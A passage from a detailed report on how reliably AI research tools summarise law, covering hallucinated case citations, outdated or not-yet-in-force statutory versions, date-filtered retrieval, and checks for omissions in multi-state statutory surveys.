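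Error rates also varied by place, from 45% in Los Angeles to 55% in London and 61% in Sydney. Curran and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained more writing about the laws of larger jurisdictions. The Australian results fit this explanation. Errors appeared in 39% of answers that cited the national Fair Work Act and in all 32 answers that cited a state law, the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. California is the most populous American state, so the error rate for a smaller state such as Wyoming is probably higher than the one for Los Angeles.

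The team asked each model each question ten times and graded the most common answer. Answers that recurred word for word more often were less likely to contain an error (rank correlation −0.89). Asking a question several times is therefore a simple way to find unreliable answers, although a model can also repeat the same mistake.

### Case citations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

Some of the highest error rates come from *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues of questions about American federal court cases. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that its rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The rates varied with the difficulty of the task, the level of the court and how well known the case was. Errors were most common for the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, according to a summary by Stanford's AI institute,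 HAI. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

The study's method also missed some errors. For questions without an answer key, the researchers compared two answers from the same model and counted a hallucination if they were inconsistent, so a model that gave the same wrong answer twice would pass. The 300 case descriptions in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues came from this study. Its method had marked 115 of them as sound, but a check against the actual cases found only 42 correct, which raised the error rate in this sample from 62% to 86%. Neither figure applies to the whole dataset, because Liu and colleagues deliberately favoured answers marked as sound when they chose the sample.

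Their experiment with eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, gives the best evidence of change over time. Each version had been the default for free users. The researchers wrote the 92 prompts by working backwards from court filings with invented citations. One prompt, for example, describes a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection, citing relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation that she pay court fees. The eight models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw.

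About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise is statistically significant, though GPT-5.1's rate is still about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. Citing more obscure cases probably doesn't explain the rise, because a version of GPT-4o cited the most obscure ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem won't disappear just because models improve.

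The experiment counts a citation as false if the case doesn't exist or if the name and the reference belong to different cases. It doesn't count real cases cited for points they don't support, misquotations or wrong page numbers, and it doesn't cover statutes. GPT-5.1's true rate of bad citations on these prompts must therefore be higher than 6.57%, perhaps much higher. But the prompts came from filings that had gone wrong, so they may be harder than typical drafting tasks.

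### From claims to answers

A system can get nearly every claim right and still make an error in many of its answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports both the share of claims that were hallucinated and the share of answers containing such a claim. It tested eight RAG systems, which paired keyword or semantic search with GPT-5, GPT-4, Mixtral-8x7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The 317 questions were about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, or a national civil code in French. The evaluation split each answer into single factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or didn't support it.

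With keyword search, GPT-5 made an average of 17.9 claims in each answer about the GDPR, and only 1.5% of them were hallucinated. If every claim has the same chance of being wrong, and one error doesn't make another more likely, then:

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − claim-level error rate)^(claims per answer)

For GPT-5 this is 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%. The observed rate was 20.1%. The table applies the same formula to three other results.

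| System | Law | Claims per answer | Claim-level error rate | Predicted answer-level rate | Observed answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4, semantic search | GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, keyword search | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, keyword search | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |

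In the first two rows, GPT-5's claim-level rate is half of GPT-4's, but its answers were so much longer that the two systems have the same answer-level rate. Someone who has to correct every sentence would prefer GPT-5, but its answers were as likely as GPT-4's to contain an error.

The formula fails badly for Llama because its errors cluster. Some answers contain several, so more of the others have none. GPT-5's errors also cluster more than the table suggests. Its 149 answers about the GDPR contained 51 hallucinated claims, all in 30 answers (about 20%), and 15 of those answers contained 36 of the claims. If the 51 claims had been scattered at random, about 29% of the answers would have had at least one. (This is higher than the formula's 24% because the published 1.5% error rate averages the rates of individual answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the claims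 gives about 1.9%.) A reader who finds one error in an answer should therefore check the rest of it more closely.

The same arithmetic makes the ChatGPT figures look worse. If each model wrote one document per prompt, the average document had about 11 citations. If errors were spread evenly, about 53% of documents would contain at least one false citation at an error rate of 6.57% per citation, and about 13% would at a rate of 1.23%.

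Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. It should never be higher than the ordinary rate, but sometimes it is. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% of answers and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. Either the two rates are based on different evidence or one of them is wrong, so the low figures for the civil code may understate the true rate.

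### Questions that assume something false

One of the questions is how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to reject the premise. Policy analysts can easily ask questions like this by accident. An analyst who asks which section lets Michigan deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefit would be making the same mistake if the state has no such power.

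Only 13 of the 317 questions had a false premise, and GPT-5 with keyword search made no errors on them. A legal expert from outside the team then wrote 142 new questions, including many more with false premises, and the researchers tested six of the eight systems on them. On the new false-premise questions, the share of answers with a hallucination ranged from 11.5% to 53.9% for the GDPR and from 6.5% to 54.8% for the civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search had rates of 30.8% and 32.3%. GPT-4 with semantic search did best on both laws.

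All six systems did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions when asked about the GDPR, and four of the six did when asked about the civil code. But in the test by Magesh and colleagues, the commercial tools did best on false-premise questions. Some false premises are presumably easier to notice than others.

The expert's questions only partly confirm the ranking of the systems, although Das and colleagues say they confirm it. The ranking roughly holds at the bottom, where the Llama systems did badly on both sets, but not at the top. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest answer-level rate on the original civil code questions, at 8.3%, but its rate on the expert's questions was 33.8%, tied for second worst of the six.

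Lou and Shin object more broadly that lawyers have usually removed irrelevant details from legal benchmark questions and put the facts in order. People without legal training may bury the important fact, leave it out, or start from a popular misconception about the law. Benchmarks may therefore show how well models do under the best conditions.

The results from Das and colleagues only partly support this. On the civil code, Llama with keyword search hallucinated in 80% of its answers when questions were written from an ordinary citizen's point of view, and in 26% when they were written from a legal expert's. GPT-5 with the same search showed the opposite pattern, hallucinating in 2.9% of its answers to the citizens' questions and 11.7% of its answers to the experts'. But the citizens' questions were mostly about plain facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing,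 so they don't test the muddled accounts that worry Lou and Shin.

### Open-ended research

Error rates are much higher when the answer isn't in a single known text. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) took most of their legal questions from the test by Magesh and colleagues. They told the models to cite a source for every factual claim, and a second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Another model then searched for the cited sources and marked a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support it. The table gives the share of hallucinated claims in the legal part of *HalluHard*.

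| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | not reported |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 46.9% | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | not reported |

Web search helped Claude but not GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest level of reasoning. Error rates rose as a conversation went on, partly because the models repeated their own earlier mistakes, so it may be safer to ask a new question in a new chat.

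These are claim-level rates, like the 1.5% for GPT-5 on the GDPR. The rates differ partly because Das and colleagues gave each system one law to search and asked questions drawn from it, while the models in *HalluHard* had to find suitable authorities themselves. The lower rate is a better guide for an analyst who loads one statute into a tool and asks about it, and the higher rate for one who asks an open question about American law.

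Even a model that has the right document can misreport it, and *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) treats this as a separate category of hallucination. Fan and colleagues exclude errors caused by outdated training data, so a claim that accurately reports a repealed law would presumably pass their test.

### Cases and statutes

Most tests of citations are about cases, but a Japanese study counted cases and legislation separately. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 essay questions to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, using three kinds of prompt for each question. A law graduate checked every reference to a law or a precedent in the 189 answers. The models hallucinated 14.8% of 2,575 references to laws and 66.9% of 441 references to precedents.

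Models may cite statutes more accurately because the same few codes come up repeatedly, while each precedent must be learned separately. The lower figure is encouraging for people who research legislation, but it leaves out some important errors. The graduate marked a reference as false if the name or number was wrong, or if a quotation contradicted the source. An answer could cite a real article, apply it to the wrong situation and still pass. In *Place Matters*, the lawyers compared each summary with the text and found a far higher error rate, although nearly all of the laws were real.

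A prompt that included the full text of the relevant statutes reduced the rate of false references from 34.7% to 22.8% for o3 and from 14.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, compared with a prompt that contained only the question.

A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model makes few references. Given only the question, GPT-4o had a lower rate than o3, at 11.7%, but it made 103 references in 21 answers while o3 made 681. Law professors gave GPT-4o's essays an average of 16 out of 100 and o3's essays 30.

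### A test in which nearly every run contains an error

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents with search tools on 3,414 questions about Chinese law in *LexAgentHallu*. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found at least one error in 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the system.

A judging model checked the whole record of the agent's work, including its plans, searches and reasoning, for 27 kinds of error, so these figures don't mean that nine out of ten answers were wrong. The questions were also unusually hard. Of those with a fixed answer, the researchers kept only the ones that six other models had got wrong on all four attempts.

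Even when an agent got one of the fixed-answer questions right, its work contained an error about the law 68% of the time on average. This might not matter to an analyst who needs only the answer, but one who copies the reasoning into a memo would probably copy some mistakes too.

### How old the tested models are

Most of these results come from models well behind the current ones. Curran and colleagues tested theirs in late 2024. The Japanese study came out in April 2026, but its version of Claude 3 Opus dates from February 2024. Das and colleagues published in August 2026, when GPT-5 was a year old. *LexAgentHallu*, from September 2026, has the newest models of any of these legal tests. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a comparison of AI models, already lists Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

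The newest models probably misstate the law less often than the models tested. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5, and larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. But the rise in errors from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 shows that a newer model can be worse at a particular task, so an analyst can't assume that the older figures are an upper limit.

Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate for the newest models, based on a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. The test has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, but the headline scores combine all six. The rate also has an unusual definition. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). If a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 16 and declines the other 16, its hallucination rate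 is 50%, although only 16% of its responses are wrong.

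## Whether the summary describes the law in force

A summary can quote a provision exactly and still be wrong if the quoted words were not in force on the relevant date. Some of the tests above, such as *HalluHard*, do not cover these errors. Such errors are also hard to notice, because the old version of a section reads as well as the new one and usually has the same number.

### An email to a landlord

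In Germany, a tenant whose landlord ends the lease can object on grounds of hardship. Section 574b of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, or BGB) sets the form of that objection. Until the end of 2024, it required "written form", which means a handwritten signature. Haufe, a German legal publisher, explains that "text form" has been enough since January 1, 2025, so the tenant can object by email.

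*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) turns this change into a test question. A landlord gives notice on February 10, 2025, and the tenant objects by email ten days later. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it lacks a handwritten signature. The landlord is wrong, although the law did require one a year earlier.

A tool with only the old text would give an answer in the landlord's favor and could quote § 574b word for word. The section exists, the quotation matches a genuine version of it, and the quoted words support the claim, so only checking the date would expose the error. A tool with only the new text would make the opposite mistake about an email from February 2024.

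New text can also appear before it takes effect. According to the Bundesrat's *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), the German parliament passed the act that changed § 574b on September 26, 2024, more than three months before the change took effect. An analyst who found the new wording that autumn could easily have reported it as current.

The same act also relaxed the rules on the form of long commercial leases. Deutscher Mieterbund (2025), the German tenants' association, lists both changes under January 1, 2025. But Arnold (2024) points out in *Die Einführung des Textformerfordernisses in der Gewerberaummiete* that the new rule covers older commercial leases in full only from January 2, 2026. That date comes from a transitional rule, which governs how a new law applies to situations that began under the old one, in a separate statute (Article 229 § 70 of the Introductory Act to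 the Civil Code). Someone who read only the lease provision in mid-2025 would have had no warning that an older lease might need different treatment.

The act does the same with the Commercial Code. Its text in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), Germany's federal law gazette, changes how long businesses must keep records under that code, but puts the rule on which records the change covers in the code's introductory act.

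### Repealed law that still applies, and expired law still in print

A repealed law can still apply to some disputes. China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law and several other statutes in 2021, but the old statutes generally still govern earlier events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 25,978 judgments from 2022 to 2024 in which Chinese courts applied the earlier statutes. A summary that called the Contract Law repealed would be correct but could mislead someone with a dispute over a 2016 guarantee.

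The opposite problem is text that remains in a code after it stops having effect, like the Michigan benefit formula for years before October 2000. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) describes a Korean example. In 2015 South Korea changed its test for which firms count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other benefits. A transitional rule let firms that had qualified under the old test keep their status until March 31, 2018. Korean amending laws put such rules in addenda, and the official consolidated text keeps every past addendum at its end, so the current decree still includes the expired rule.

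Bae wrote the status rules as a computer program and compared its results with listed companies' own disclosures. The program matched 83% to 86% of the disclosures before Bae added the transitional rule and 89% to 90% afterward. So a correct reading of the main text alone would have given the wrong answer for a noticeable share of firms.

The latest document can also be the wrong one. The U.S. Internal Revenue Service publishes the inflation-adjusted amounts for each tax year in the autumn before that year begins. Someone preparing a 2025 return in December 2025 who used the newest document would get the amounts for 2026.

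### Date filters against web search

Prior and colleagues tested how well models handle changes in the law, using 312 questions about six German statutes. A model drafted the questions from pairs of old and new versions of the statutes, and three people with legal training rejected more than half of the drafts. In 115 questions, the law had changed after the tested models' training data ended. In the other 197, the events happened under an earlier version of the law, and answering 84 of these required several provisions.

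The researchers tested five models in four settings. The models had no sources in the first, web search in the second, and retrieval with a date filter in the other two. For the filter, software read the date in the question and discarded every version of the law that was not valid then. One retrieval setting then searched the remaining text by similarity of meaning, and the other had the model pick sections from the statute's table of contents.

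The table shows how often each model reached the correct legal result, as graded by another model. A legal expert who scored 192 of the answers mostly agreed with those grades.

| Model | Law that the question needs | No sources | Web search | Date filter, similarity search | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
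| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Changed after training | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Earlier version, one provision | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Earlier version, several provisions | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier version, one provision | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier version, several provisions | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Earlier version, one provision | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
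| DeepSeek v3.2 | Earlier version, several provisions | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

Both systems with a date filter beat web search in every row. The filter removes the wrong versions before the model sees anything, so the model can't choose one by mistake. Web search has no such filter, and most pages about a statute describe its current version. Consistent with this explanation, models using web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) on questions about events after October 2014 than on older ones, while the other settings showed no significant difference. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter from their own system, its accuracy fell substantially.

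The comparison still favors the filtered systems somewhat. They searched the same database of dated statutes that the researchers had used to write the questions, while the web-search models had to find old German law online. The questions also include the date of the events, which analysts often leave out. The filter can't help if the date is missing or isn't the relevant one.

The figures for models without sources are also hard to interpret, because the prompt restricted these models to the legal texts provided, although there were none. This probably explains some of the refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 single-provision questions. But many questions had a yes-or-no answer, so a guess would often be right. ChatGPT-5.1's 40% is lower than a coin toss would give on such questions, presumably because the old rule led it to the opposite answer. None of its answers had fully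 correct reasoning.

Even with the filter, 83% to 87% of answers about recent changes reached the right result, but only 46% to 51% had fully correct reasoning, so the explanations need a separate check.

### Why similarity search can't pick the version

French tax law shows why a search needs an explicit date. Article 219 of the tax code sets the standard corporate tax rate, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The versions are otherwise nearly identical, so their embeddings are nearly identical, and a search by meaning can't reliably identify the version that applied in 2019. Many legal tools avoid this problem by indexing only the current text, but then they can't retrieve earlier versions.

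In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) gave eleven models 209 questions about past French tax figures. The models answered 3.0% correctly without sources and 2.7% when they received the current text of the relevant article. With a search that selected the version in force on the date in the question, they answered 98.3% correctly.

The two low scores mostly result from the test's design. The researchers kept only questions that every model had failed beforehand, and for all but one of those questions, the current article did not contain the answer. The scores therefore don't show that an ordinary legal tool gets 97% of tax questions wrong. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that even fairly weak models can find the right figure when given the right version of the article.

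### Knowing both versions and choosing the wrong one

In a real dispute, someone first has to work out which date determines the version of the law that applies. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from the Chinese judgments and asking which provisions applied. An answer was correct only if it named both the provision and the version that the court had cited.

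All nine models scored above 70 out of 100 when the new Civil Code governed the case, and below 25 when older law did. Most of the errors came from applying the new code to old events. Missing knowledge of the old law doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the models could identify which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time.

The researchers also tested a reminder to consider when the events took place and whether the new law applied to them retroactively, without saying which law to prefer. On old-law cases, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 13.5 to 47.4 and GPT-5.4's from 23.7 to 41.6, at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, from 1.4 to 11.3. An analyst can easily add such a reminder to any prompt, but the models still scored too low to be relied on.

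Newer models do better without a reminder, but they still score much lower on old-law cases than on new-law cases. At the highest reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.3 on old-law cases and 71.7 on new-law cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.9 and 74.3.

Models are also better at checking whether a given version of a statute was in force than at naming the version that was. In *LexKairos*, a benchmark of Chinese law by Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), the best model correctly named the version in force on a given date about 61% of the time. When given both a version and a date and asked whether that version was in force, the same model was right 93% of the time. The difference is large, even though guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

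### Confident answers about amended law in India

The Indian audit in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found errors in the other direction. In early 2026 the researchers tested three consumer products, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI, on 60 short contract cases. Ten of the cases concerned the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act, which made it harder for courts to refuse to order a party to carry out its contract. For each case, the products had to give a verdict, cite an authority and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a wrong verdict with a confidence score of 9 or 10 as a high-confidence error.

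| Product | Correct, other 50 cases | Correct, 10 cases on the 2018 amendments | Wrong, all 60 cases | High-confidence errors, all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46 (92%) | 7 | 7 | 4 (6.7%) |
| Perplexity | 40 (80%) | 6 | 14 | 9 (15.0%) |
| Meta AI | 36 (72%) | 5 | 19 | 19 (31.7%) |

All of Meta AI's errors came with high confidence. The prompt may have contributed by telling the products to answer like a justice of India's Supreme Court and give a definitive verdict.

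In one case, a seller broke a contract, and the buyer hired someone else to complete it without first notifying the seller. The amended act requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity's answer gave a made-up seven-day period. Another case depended on whether the amendments apply to contracts made before 2018. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that they do not, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the question unsettled. Meta AI's answer treated the question as settled and gave a confidence rating of 10 out of 10.

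The researchers suspect that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the newer statute in the models' training data. This is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. Each product got only one fewer case right on the amendments than on the ten cases about damages and contract terms, so the amendments may just be one of the harder topics.

The models leaned towards the new law in the Chinese study but seem to have leaned towards the old law in the Indian one, so an analyst can't correct for the problem by assuming that a model is always out of date.

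### Models that rebuild the text

If there is no official archive of a law's old versions, a model could in theory reconstruct them by applying each amendment to the previous version. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1-mini on 908 amendments to four German codes in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*. The result matched the official text exactly in 50.3% of cases, but in only 20.5% when the model had to apply several amendments in a row (2.8 on average).

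The inexact versions scored above 90% for similarity to the real ones, but a legal expert who reviewed 100 of them judged that 36 materially changed the meaning of the section and another 12 affected people's rights. The model was small even for its time, and some errors came from extracting text from the gazette's PDF files, so a current model would probably do better. A reconstructed version still needs to be compared with the amending acts before anyone quotes it.

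### When the amendment record has a gap

Software can also check whether a law is still in force by using a table that lists which document replaced which, but such tables are rarely complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when a model reviews an answer with an incomplete table. They used internet technical standards rather than laws, but the task is similar. Each answer named the document that specified something on a given date, and the reviewing model had to say whether a newer document had replaced it by that date.

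The researchers used 48 real cases in which one document had replaced another, and gave four models the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. When the record of replacements was correct, each model caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. An ordinary database lookup would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

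| Model | No record, texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Although the models still had both documents, the record made every one of them worse at finding the errors the record had missed. In most of the failures, including all 23 of Gemini's, the model raised no objection. The models still missed most of the errors even when the record was true, as with "no replacement recorded".

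With a warning, three of the models recovered most of the detections they had lost, but false alarms also returned. Of 48 documents that a later one had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight and Gemini six. Neither had flagged any when the record was marked "in force" without a warning. The warning is probably still worth including when checking whether a law is current, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check against the official text.

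The models may do worse on legislation than on these standards. When the old and new documents had nearly the same title, Claude caught 30 of 33 replacements from the texts alone, compared with 7 of 15 when the titles differed. Amending acts often have titles unlike those of the laws they change. For example, the act that let German tenants object by email is called the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act.

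### How to check a version

People also rely on outdated versions of the law. In October 2019, a German appeals court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. According to the 2025 study by Prior and colleagues, the court relied on noise limits that a looser regulation had replaced two years earlier. A model's summary could easily contain the same kind of mistake, and an analyst can usually find it in four steps.

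The first step is to establish the relevant date. For the tenant's email, this is February 20, 2025, when the tenant objected, not the date of a later court hearing or the analyst's memo. For a memo on current policy, it is the date the memo will go out.

The next step is to compare the summary with the official consolidated text, which is the statute with its amendments worked in. Germany's free official site, Gesetze im Internet, has only the current wording. It would show that § 574b now requires text form, but not what it required in 2024.

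The next step is to read the amendment notes, which list the acts that changed the text and sometimes the dates. These notes also show whether a copy is out of date. The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Verbrauchervertrags- und des Versicherungsvertragsrechts*, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt on February 5, 2026, lists an act of December 22, 2025 as the Civil Code's most recent previous amendment. A copy used that February is missing at least one amendment if its note ends with an earlier act. The missing amendment may not affect § 574b, because the note covers the whole code.

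Finally, the analyst searches the gazette for acts published after the last one in the note, checks whether they change the section, and reads their provisions on commencement and transition. Those provisions may be in a different statute, as with the commercial leases, so reading the whole amending act is safer than reading only the part about the section.

How much work this takes depends on the country's official sources.

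| Official source | What it offers | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Gesetze im Internet (Germany) | Current federal statutes | No past versions, and amendments can appear late |
| Bundesgesetzblatt (Germany) | The authoritative text of each amending act | No consolidated text, so the reader has to combine the acts |
| Légifrance (France) | Every version of an article, with start and end dates | Versions not yet in force, some dated as late as 2031 |
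| National Law Information Center (South Korea) | Every version, with its effective date | Expired addenda at the foot of the current text |
| Michigan Legislature | Current statutes, with a history of amendments | The last public act included, which each copy states |

The German site can take a long time to add changes to the law. Prior and colleagues report that on July 30, 2025, it still lacked an amendment, in effect since May 14, 2024, to a telecommunications privacy law. This is a single example, and delays in other countries seem to be poorly documented. Many German researchers use buzer.de, a private site with dated versions going back to about 2006, but its text is unofficial.

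Even the right version of a law may not contain the answer. One French tax provision has a price ceiling per square metre that rises with an official index every year, and the current figure appears in administrative guidance, not in the code. People can also disagree about whether an old transitional rule still applies. Bae's reading of what happened to Korean firms after March 2018 matched 130 of the 189 disclosures that could distinguish it from the rival reading. This supports Bae's reading but doesn't settle the law.

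An analyst can also test whether a research tool handles dates before relying on it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) proposes a suitable standard: given a provision and a date, the tool should return the text in force on that date or indicate that there was none. For § 574b, the analyst could ask what form a tenant's objection needed on December 31, 2024, and what form it needed on January 1, 2025. If the two answers are the same, the tool is not taking the date into account.

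## Whether a survey of many jurisdictions is complete

A statutory survey shows how laws in many jurisdictions treat one legal question, often in a table with a row for each state. The checks described so far start from something in the summary, such as a citation, a quotation or a date, but a row that reads "no such law" has none of these. To show that the row is wrong, an analyst would have to find a provision in the state's code or regulations without knowing its number or wording.

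### Why omissions are hard to check

A wrong "yes" is easier to catch than a wrong "no". When Afane and colleagues used Westlaw's AI survey tool to check whether Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefit, it returned "yes" with citations to three statutes and a regulation. The four provisions cover child support, arrangements between states, overpaid unemployment benefit and collection within the food-stamp program, and none of them authorizes the deduction. Reading them took time but settled the question. If the tool had wrongly returned "no", the researchers would have had no citations to check and would have had to search Alaska's law themselves.

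The same problem affects much larger searches. Stanford RegLab's *Hidden in Plain Text* describes a search for discriminatory laws in the codes of 9,623 American municipalities, about 9 million sections. A language model flagged nearly 10,000 laws and people reviewed those, so a discriminatory law the model failed to flag would probably have gone unread.

Language models are also bad at detecting gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify deleted parts of poems, number sequences and code changes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models comparing an original with an edited copy were good at finding added text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on deletions. Newer models may do better, but a survey is harder to check because the model has no complete original to compare it with.

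Asking a model smaller questions seems to help find omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives an example in which a model judged a whole clinical note at once and passed it despite a missing fact. Checking one fact at a time found the omission. For a survey, the equivalent is to ask about each state separately.

### The Labor Department's survey

Each American state writes its own unemployment insurance law within a federal framework, so all the states must address the same basic questions. The U.S. Department of Labor compares their laws in a yearly publication, the *Comparison of State Unemployment Insurance Laws*. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports that about six lawyers spend roughly six months on the comparison. It runs to some 200 pages. The 2023 edition has 86 tables, most with 53 rows, for the states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico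 and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

Hariri and Ho turned that edition into a benchmark called LaborBench. They wrote a question for each column of a table, inserted each jurisdiction's name, and used the table's entry as the correct answer. For example, one column became a question about whether a claimant can choose to have state income tax withheld from benefits.

Some tables list only the states that depart from the federal rule. One lists states whose definition of "employer" differs from the federal one, which uses a test of 20 weeks or $1,500 in wages. To get a yes-or-no question for every state, Hariri and Ho marked the listed states "yes" and all the others "no". This is a sensible way to read the table, but it also assigns "no" to any state that the lawyers overlooked. A tool that correctly finds the overlooked law is then marked wrong.

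### How STARA searches a code

An ordinary retrieval system passes only the few best matches to a language model. That can work for a question with one answer, but a survey needs every match. STARA, the system that Surani and colleagues built, instead has a model read thousands of provisions one at a time.

1. The software splits the code into its smallest numbered units and records where each one sits in the hierarchy. It then combines or divides them into chunks of about 1,000 words, because the researchers found that provisions under 100 words often lacked context and those over 2,000 words were too complex for the model.
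2. It attaches the context that each chunk needs: the headings above it, the definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and later provisos that change its meaning. For example, § 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code defines terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41", so STARA attaches those definitions wherever the chapter uses the terms.
3. The user describes what counts as a match, and a model expands the description into detailed criteria. A keyword filter then cuts the code to a shortlist of several thousand provisions. Users can search the whole code instead, but it costs more.
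4. A language model compares each provision on the shortlist with the criteria, decides whether it is relevant and gives its reasons.

In the mobile-home example, STARA should attach the definition of "dwelling" to section 14, so the model would receive both. The keyword filter is a weaker point because the provisions it excludes never reach the model.

The attached context mainly reduces false positives. In a search for federal crimes, a version of STARA with only basic instructions already found 99% of the known ones, but its precision was 58%, compared with 98% for the full system. Provisions that look like crimes are easy to find, but the model needs more context to reject those that only set civil penalties.

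### Checking STARA against older lists

Surani and colleagues tried STARA on three subjects for which people had already compiled lists.

| Subject | Already on the list | Share of those that STARA found | New findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 99.8% | 514 | 98% |
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 99.5% | 5,365 | 96% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 100% | 33 | 94% |

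The new findings are impressive, but recall was measured only against provisions that people had already found. The researchers who compiled the list of crimes searched for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". STARA also starts with keywords, so both could miss a crime with unusual wording.

The precision figures come from samples of 50 results per subject, which mixed old and new findings. If 2% of STARA's 1,983 criminal sections were wrong, or about 40 sections, and all 40 were among the 514 new ones, about 8% of the new findings would be wrong. An earlier version of the paper reported 2,305 criminal provisions because it counted some sections more than once.

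Two city employees did worse than STARA at finding the commissions. Each searched part of San Francisco's code for about two hours. One found 21 of the 35 known bodies there, and the other found 30.

General research tools did much worse. When the researchers asked for every federal crime, Google's Gemini Deep Research found 14% of the known ones, Westlaw's AI survey tool found 7% and OpenAI's Deep Research found 4%, each in its best of three attempts. Westlaw's tool also cited 121 provisions that don't exist. But it is designed to compare jurisdictions, so listing every crime in a single huge code was not a typical task for it.

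### Too many states or too few

Afane and colleagues published the main test of survey tools in March 2026. They tested STARA and the survey tools in Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types from LaborBench, and compared the results with those of the best ordinary RAG system that Hariri and Ho had tested.

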